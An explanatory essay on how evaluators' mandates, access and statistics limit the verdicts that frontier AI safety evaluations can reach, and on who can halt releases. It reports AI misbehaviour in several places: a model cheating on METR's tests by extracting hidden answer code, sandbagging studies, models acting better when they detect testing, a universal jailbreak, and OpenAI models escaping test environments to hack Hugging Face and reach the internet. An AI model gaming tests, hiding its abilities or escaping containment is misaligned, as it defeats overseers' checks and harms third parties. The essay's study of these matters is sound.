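# How evaluator mandates limit which verdicts AI safety evaluations can reach

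## What is an evaluator's mandate, and which verdicts can an evaluation return?

AI safety evaluators test AI models and check developers' claims about them to find out whether the models could cause serious harm. They focus mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they may test whether a model can break into a computer network, do an AI researcher's job, or help a novice make a pathogen. Evaluators also read companies' accounts of their safeguards and judge whether those accounts are well supported.

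An evaluator's mandate is what it may examine, conclude, publish and require. Its charter sets these terms, usually along with a contract and sometimes a law. Its verdict is the conclusion it issues, which is separate from the test results that support it and from any decision someone makes based on it. The mandate matters to anyone reading a verdict, because if an evaluator could not have recommended against releasing a model, the lack of that recommendation does not mean it cleared the model.

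### Who evaluates

Companies test their own models first. Their internal red teams attack the models to find failures, and their safety groups design tests and write up the risks.

Third-party evaluators come from outside the company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research investigates whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), staff from all three and from a fourth organisation, Goodfire, now work inside OpenAI as embedded assessors, with some access to its internal systems.

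Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch.

People sometimes call all these outsiders auditors, but most of them do less than the word implies. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party, meant to assure others that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier AI, they say, this requires deep access to non-public information. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked readers not to regard its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access a proper evaluation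 needed. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform the decision to deploy.

### From a test to a release

Suppose a company has trained a model, Larch, and wants to sell access to it, but Larch could help people make biological weapons. Nobody is going to test that directly, so the evaluator uses a proxy. It runs what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as an uplift study, which compares how people do a task with and without the model. Forty volunteers with biology degrees each plan a difficult laboratory procedure, twenty with Larch and twenty with only a search engine. Experts grade twelve of the Larch group's plans as workable, compared with five of the other group's. The test result is these two numbers, which the evaluator's staff produced.

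The same staff then have to interpret the numbers. Larch may have helped, or the better biologists may have happened to be in the Larch group. CSET points to a study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model. Producing a pathogen also takes much more than a workable plan. Suppose the evaluator checks the volunteers' backgrounds and concludes that Larch gives real help with planning, but that the study leaves open whether it helps with laboratory work.

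To reach a verdict, the evaluator has to compare that reading with something, such as a claim about the model. Larch's maker had claimed that the model gives people of this kind no significant help, and the evaluator concludes that the claim is wrong. It may then recommend that the company add a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions before it sells access. The company's executives then decide whether to release Larch with the filter, release it without the filter, wait, or shelve it.

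The evaluator ran the test, interpreted the results and reached the verdict. It may or may not have been allowed to make the recommendation. As is usual, it took no part in the decision. METR, for example, says its purpose is to publish evidence so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. OpenAI gives outside evaluators the narrower job of responding to the company's claims. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations.

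"The decision" is also a simplification, because a developer can make more than one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. Engineers at Larch's maker may have been using the model for weeks before an outside evaluator saw it. A verdict that arrives in time for the public launch can still be too late for the decision to use the model in-house.

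### Thresholds, risk reports and safety cases

Evaluators tend to judge a few standard kinds of claim. One is whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says stronger protections are needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, contains several such thresholds. One covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers the automation of AI research. Anthropic counts that threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

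"Doubles" here means that two years of ordinary progress happen in one year. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, effective scale multiplies by 3 × 3 = 9. Because progress compounds, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

Crossing a threshold changes what the developer ought to be able to show, but it does not make the model unsafe. It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the automated-research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

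A risk report is a company's written argument, with supporting evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's reports are meant to describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what the company does to prevent it, and then to assess the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it. The company publishes them with some material redacted. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* praises the reports' transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting, which is why outside review of them matters.

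A safety case is narrower and more demanding than a risk report. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It fails if it concludes only that the risk is moderate, though a risk report can legitimately conclude that. For Larch, the top claim might be that selling filtered access will not make a biological attack significantly more likely. Smaller claims would support it, such as that the filter catches dangerous questions, that users cannot easily get around it, and that thieves cannot easily copy the model. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an evaluator can challenge any of them. Anthropic recommends something close to this for the whole industry, writing that a developer past a given threshold should make a "strong argument" that certain harms will not follow. It does not promise unconditionally to meet that standard itself, arguing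 that no single company can keep the industry safe alone.

### Five kinds of verdict

The most modest verdict is a capability finding, which states whether a model can do a particular task. An evaluation can also judge whether a company's claim is true, whether the company's evidence supports it, or both. The two questions can have different answers. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, but found the report's own evidence inadequate to establish it.

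Test results alone cannot establish that a model is "safe enough". That verdict requires a stated use, since Larch behind a filter for vetted hospitals poses different risks from Larch as a free download. It also requires a bar, which is a set limit on acceptable risk. Without one, an evaluator can report a level of risk but cannot pass or fail anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a level when it puts the "alignment risk" of an earlier model at "very low". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a bar. It allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the company had put the required safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. An outsider with enough access could have checked a model against that rule.

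Where to set the bar is partly a question of values, so an evaluator cannot settle it with more testing alone. Anthropic's older policies aimed for an acceptable absolute level of risk, regardless of what other companies did. The company now argues that the risk from the whole industry matters most, and that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued. Someone who accepts this argument might pass Larch because rival models are worse, while someone who applies an absolute bar might fail it, even if both agree on every experimental result. An evaluator asked only whether Larch is "safe" therefore still needs to know which standard to apply.

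"Halt" is also ambiguous because it can be a finding, a recommendation or an order. An evaluator who finds that the conditions for stopping are met needs a bar to judge against, such as a company's statement that it would not release a certain kind of model. To recommend that the company stop, the evaluator needs permission to give advice. To order it to stop, the evaluator needs power over the company, which evidence alone never confers. Under Anthropic's policy, the developer holds a power to halt, since it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. It also matters which activity is to halt, since training, internal use and public sale can stop separately. A model that falls short of "safe enough" does not always call for a halt, because a better filter may be all it needs.

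The last verdict is "unable to conclude", a formal statement that the evaluator had too little evidence or access to judge. AISI was in this position with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that six hours of expert red teaming turned up a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration. Transformer concluded that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model was safe to release. An inconclusive verdict constrains a developer only if some rule attaches a consequence to it. Where release is the default, it has much the same practical effect as a pass.

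One evaluation can return several of these verdicts. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were discarded (with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours). METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR therefore reached no conclusion about the time horizon, but it did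 return a capability finding and a threshold judgement. The judgement is reasonable, but it rests more on the trend and OpenAI's scores than on METR's test.

### Four ways to block a verdict

An unreachable verdict is one that an evaluator could not issue under its mandate whatever the evidence showed. To test whether a verdict is unreachable, we can suppose that the evaluator has the strongest possible evidence for it and ask whether the evaluator could then issue it. Because the test assumes the evidence is available, any remaining obstacle comes from the mandate or the evaluator's circumstances.

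The test is worth running in both directions. If Larch's evaluator had proof that the model cannot help anyone do harm, could it write "safe enough"? If it had a recording of an untrained volunteer producing a dangerous virus on Larch's instructions, could it write "halt"? A mandate may allow only one of these verdicts, in which case even an honest evaluator's record will be skewed toward that verdict.

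Sometimes the terms forbid the verdict or place it outside the remit. If the contract covers only computer hacking, the evaluator cannot return the verdict even with the recording. Such remits are common, and companies play a large part in setting them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to. Transluce's six-week pilot at the company examines how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception. It does not cover whether OpenAI should release a given model.

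In other cases the evaluator can reach a verdict but is not allowed to publish it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A damning verdict on an internal model can therefore reach only that committee, so the test of whether a verdict is reachable must specify the audience. A developer can also have the power to restrict a verdict without using it. METR noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information, but that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

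An evaluator may also be allowed to reach and publish a verdict but have something to lose by doing so. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet launch dates. Outside evaluators face a different pressure, because they need a company's goodwill to examine a closed model before its release. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but twelve of the fifteen model evaluations listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships with the developer, and the three without company involvement all concerned openly downloadable Chinese models. The thought experiment is a poor test for this problem, because most evaluators faced with the virus recording would speak up and accept the consequences. The pressure has more effect when the evidence is middling, since an evaluator can then soften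 "significant concerns" into "areas for improvement" without lying.

Finally, the evidence needed to support a verdict may be unobtainable. Such a verdict is still reachable in the sense used here, because the evaluator could issue it if the evidence turned up. How far tests alone can support "safe enough" is a question of this kind. But missing evidence is easy to confuse with a narrow mandate, so it helps to ask whether wider access would have produced the evidence. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that takes deep access to internal systems. Different contract terms could remove much of that limit. Ruling out serious deception by the company itself is harder. Brundage and colleagues reserve that for the highest of their four levels of audit assurance, and they consider the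 top two levels not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. New terms could remove some of the organisational obstacles, but not the technical ones.

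## Could tests alone show that a model is safe enough?

Tests alone can come close to showing that a model is safe enough when the harms in question are common. They cannot do so for rare catastrophic harms, and no change to an evaluator's charter or contract would fix that. An evaluator who declines to certify a model against a one-in-a-million disaster may be declining because current science can't support that verdict. Some of the shortfall, though, comes from terms the mandate sets, such as how many days the evaluator gets and whether it may retrain the model.

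### What a failed attempt shows

A model that writes a working attack on a piece of software during a test has shown that it can write such attacks. If it fails, the evaluator has learned only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that much effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations give a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound, because someone may later get the same model to do more.

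Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws called buffer overflows on one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had read 5% as the model's ceiling would have been wrong by a factor of twenty.

How much this matters depends on the threat. To assess misuse, an evaluator needs to get more out of the model than an attacker could, but not everything the model can do. An evaluator who has a version without safety training, and permission to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples), has a large advantage over a criminal with an ordinary account, provided nobody steals the model. A model acting on its own against its developer's wishes is harder to assess, since it might use abilities that no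 human tester has managed to draw out. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could in principle assess the risk of misuse, given far more effort than evaluators now make, but cannot robustly assess autonomous models.

A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists the assumptions behind the step from "we could not make it do this" to "it is safe". One is that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. Another is that a model that fails the proxy task cannot do the real one. For Larch, the hypothetical model with a talent for biology, that assumption fails if someone could make a pathogen by a route the planning exercise never covered. A third is that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Forecasts about the next model also assume that milder "precursor" abilities will appear first, early enough for someone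 to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and defend each assumption.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, later directly tested the assumption about drawing out full ability. They studied models that hide their abilities during evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones, and classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. But training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. This training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

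That weakens the claim about upper bounds, at least for tasks where someone can write down a correct answer. If a little training brings out a hidden ability, an evaluator does not need to detect that the model was hiding it. Barnett and Thiergart had allowed for this, but argued that the method would fail for superhuman skills because nobody has examples to train on. Taylor and colleagues used questions with clear answers, so their results do not refute that argument. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. Fine-tuning also requires permission, which a contract can grant or withhold.

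The lower bound that tests place on a model's abilities has also turned out to be less useful than it sounds. Correct answers to hard virology questions show that a model can answer such questions, but not that it poses a high risk. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. Evaluators can therefore lack the evidence for a verdict of "halt" as well as for one of "safe enough".

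### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an evaluator sends Larch n dangerous requests and Larch refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 such trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to eight AI test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high. At that rate, Larch would fail about a hundred times if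 its users sent ten million such requests, and a single failure involving a pathogen might be enough to cause serious harm.

Kaur aims to defend tests by working out what they can support. If a model passes all 520 prompts in a test, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 rise by a factor of only 1.3.

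Kaur also shows that when harm is common enough, a clean run provides more evidence than a single failure. This only partly answers Barnett and Thiergart. At a 1% failure rate, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one suggests that the rate is lower. The result also concerns how often a model fails, not whether it can do the dangerous thing at all. On that question, one reproducible success is nearly conclusive, while a clean run is almost no evidence that the model can't do it.

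The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but trials on a model seldom are. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. Test-writers also tend to start from a few templates and reword them, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction for this divides the number of trials, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to prompts from the same template. If Larch's 300 prompts came from twelve templates, with 25 prompts each, and ρ were a modest 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4. The 300 trials would then be worth about 88, and the bound would loosen from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur notes that this is a rough approximation.

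Test prompts also don't look much like real use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, though, and a benchmark of attacks should look different from ordinary traffic. For catastrophic risk, the comparison that matters is with real attackers' prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Without some assumption linking the test to actual use, a clean result puts no limit on failures after release, because they could all come from a kind of request that the test barely covered.

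*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one partial way around these limits. The researchers measure the probability that each query draws out a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, which allows extrapolation. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and the attackers in the misuse experiments did not adapt to the model's replies.

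Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) addressed the mismatch with real use more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release, though one was too low by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, although they were usually more accurate where rates had changed substantially. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

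Only the developer holds those recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. An outside evaluator whose contract gave access to the recent conversations could therefore make better forecasts, but still could not rule out a very rare catastrophe.

A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. Kaur imagines an expert attack that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, and to get real ones, an evaluator would have to try the attack on a reference model known to have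 the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how well their tests do against them.

### When the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, can undermine even a large and well-designed evaluation, because the model may behave better when it suspects a test. Tests are often easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked which were evaluations, it flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test and 5.38% of real conversations. The giveaways included exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution.py". The model flagged the researchers' simulated conversations far less often than traditional tests, at rates close to those for real conversations.

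A model's awareness that it is being tested can also change the result. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while inserting thoughts about being evaluated reduced it. Models can therefore look safer in a test than they are.

Testers cannot measure how well a model recognises tests just by counting how often it mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. For example, the UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. It used simulated scenarios like those in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*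 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. The institute found no sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, better than either earlier model (guessing would give 50%).

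Apollo Research tested the same model but declined to give a formal assessment, according to a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. Apollo received two early versions, on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo declined because it concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. The summary says Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

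Apollo said that useful experiments would take time, not that the model was too clever to test. Anthropic had released the system card by 6 February, less than two weeks after Apollo first got access. Evaluation awareness made the evidence weak, and the schedule left little time to improve it. A longer engagement might have produced a conclusive verdict. Apollo was at least free to return an inconclusive one, and Anthropic published it.

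Anthropic released the model based on other evidence. Its researchers had tried weakening the model's internal representations of being tested, and concluded that awareness of testing might be modestly reducing bad behaviour. They believed that a much less aware Opus 4.6 would have scored only slightly worse. This evidence is useful, but it came from the developer, and the outside evaluator had left the question open.

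### Who has to prove what?

Apollo found nothing egregious, which is consistent with either releasing the model or withholding it. The release can go ahead if a model counts as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, but Apollo's work gives no reason to release a model that must first be shown to be safe.

*Shifting the burden of proof*, an online essay, argues for the second presumption. It opposes the view that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals (now METR) can find nothing wrong with it. The essay points out that developers have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors, that some dangers may escape every available test, and that a catastrophe would do far more harm than a delay. It compares AI developers with drug companies, which must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes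 a legal version of the case, drawing on Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* proceedings, in which he reasoned that the party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it.

The data alone cannot determine which presumption is right, because the decision also depends on people's prior beliefs and how much they fear each kind of mistake. Kaur's rule is to release a model when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L, where L is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from a needless delay.

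Suppose Larch's failure rate is either 1%, which is too high, or 0.5%, which is acceptable. If Larch gets through 458 prompts without a failure, the odds that its rate is 1% fall tenfold. An executive who started at even odds now puts them at 1 to 10. She thinks releasing an unsafe model would be five times as bad as a needless delay, so she requires odds of 1 to 5 or lower, and she releases Larch. A regulator who started at the same odds and interprets the result the same way thinks an unsafe release would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. He requires 1 to 100, so he holds Larch back. To satisfy him, Larch would have to get through 915 prompts without a failure. If the two possible rates were 1 in 10,000 and half that, it would have to get through 92,097.

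The standard reply is that demanding proof of safety would block every release. *Declare and Justify* partly supports this reply. Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators stop the development of high-risk systems whose assumptions are not very likely to hold, yet they concede that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. For autonomous systems, they do not know how anyone could justify the assumption that testers have drawn out a model's full ability. Applied literally, their rule would prevent evaluators using current methods from passing any system that a regulator classed as high-risk, however well it did in testing. Barnett and Thiergart might accept that, since they favour "conservative red lines" that halt development well before tests show real danger.

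The reply is much weaker against a demand for strong evidence than against a demand for proof. How strong the evidence must be depends on the bar for "safe enough". *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, another online essay, calls safety checks meaningless where no standard exists. Some readers rightly objected that when capable testers try and fail to make a model dangerous, their failure is at least some evidence of safety.

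Drug regulators approve drugs without certainty, and an AI developer could likewise carry the burden of proof and still release models. For common harms, it could use tests to show that a model meets a stated bar. For rare catastrophes, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. In Larch's case, that might mean showing who can use the model, how well the company monitors them and how hard the model would be to steal. But safety cases for general-purpose models may not be straightforward to design, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also puts the burden of proof on developers. A regulator who insisted on them today would probably hold back some safe models.

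There are also options between release and halt. When Anthropic's biology results were ambiguous, it released its models with the safeguards a dangerous model would need, as a precaution. But it found that the same uncertainty was a weak basis for asking the rest of the industry to act. A rule can set one limit for passing a model and another for stopping it, and specify what happens when a result like Apollo's falls between them.

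## Can a company's own safety staff stop a release?

At OpenAI, safety staff can recommend stopping a release, but executives make the decision, and a committee of the board can overrule them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also kept the decision inside the company. OpenAI halted parts of its work several times in 2026, usually after a model had done something it shouldn't have. It has not said whether anyone opposed those halts, so they reveal little about how much power its safety staff have.

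### Who advises and who decides

If OpenAI had built Larch, its own biology specialists would run the tests. In August 2026, OpenAI denied a *Financial Times* report, covered in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), that it had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. It said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that separate people are now responsible for separate subjects, and Constantin objected that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more. That could matter for Larch if the danger came from a combination of skills, such as designing a pathogen and hacking a laboratory supplier to get the ingredients.

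The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, this group assesses the model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can stop a release that the chief executive wants. In *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, Peters reported in 2024 that the committee would have authority to delay launches. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. Soon afterwards, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so.

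Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model could go ahead. They then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. But Anthropic had given the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who also led its scientific work.

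Google DeepMind's 2025 framework came closest to requiring a "safe enough" verdict. If a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, an internal governance body had to judge the safety case adequate before the company could make the model generally available.

| Body | Role | "Stop" | "Safe enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Can recommend it | Can recommend it |
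| OpenAI's leadership | Decides | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees, can overrule | Yes | Can let a release stand |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Decide | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's board and Trust (2025 policy) | Receive the decision | No separate verdict | No separate verdict |
| Google DeepMind's governance bodies (2025 framework) | Decide on the safety case | By rejecting it | By accepting it |

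An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies it covered had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards fell short. Anthropic has since loosened its commitment, and its current policy makes pausing optional.

OpenAI's rule is firmer, but its standard is vague. The company cannot release a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability to users until the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient, the leadership's decision stands unless the board intervenes.

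The rule also covers only some dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law, estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Staff who thought a model was dangerously persuasive would therefore have a much weaker basis for demanding a stop than staff who thought it could hack a power station.

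### What made OpenAI stop?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) did not name. No release review could have prevented this, since it happened during testing. At the time, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

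OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's staged response to the attack. OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to see which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post came out.

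OpenAI gave two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI made that determination on 7 August. Three days later, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) described a halt to some internal activities with a new model because of the threat it might pose. So evidence about what a model could do contributed to a stop before anyone had shown that the model had caused harm. It's unclear whether the evidence would have been enough without the attack.

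OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards before release, but it did not keep Astra from the public, so even OpenAI's most serious capability verdict does not by itself stop a release.

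The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model training on a search task reached a public chatbot. The model was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted until 1 October.

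OpenAI explained the decision in terms of a safety case, its argument for why the training was safe to run. That argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption turned out to be false, so the argument no longer held. This is a good reason to stop, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. But no evaluation had exposed the false assumption before OpenAI learned of it from an escape.

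Stopping the run was also harder than it should have been. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff who received a top-priority alert should pause the activity if they could not rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff took five times as long as that to pause the run.

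OpenAI has not named the person or committee that ordered either pause. In both explanations, the company wrote only that "we" had done so. The Safety Advisory Group may have insisted, or the executives may have wanted to stop as soon as they heard what had happened. If the executives stopped voluntarily, the pauses do not show that anyone else could have made them stop.

Commercial interests can also favour a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By 2 September it too had paused some training. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public, and now seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety. A pause can reassure investors who have just read about rogue agents. This weakens the claim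 that executives will always resist a halt, but it also makes the pauses weaker evidence that safety staff have power over executives.

### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI has since added checks that a model has to pass before work continues. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) described a mandatory evaluation of Astra's alignment before wider use inside the company. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases "aspirational" because new abilities make AI models harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

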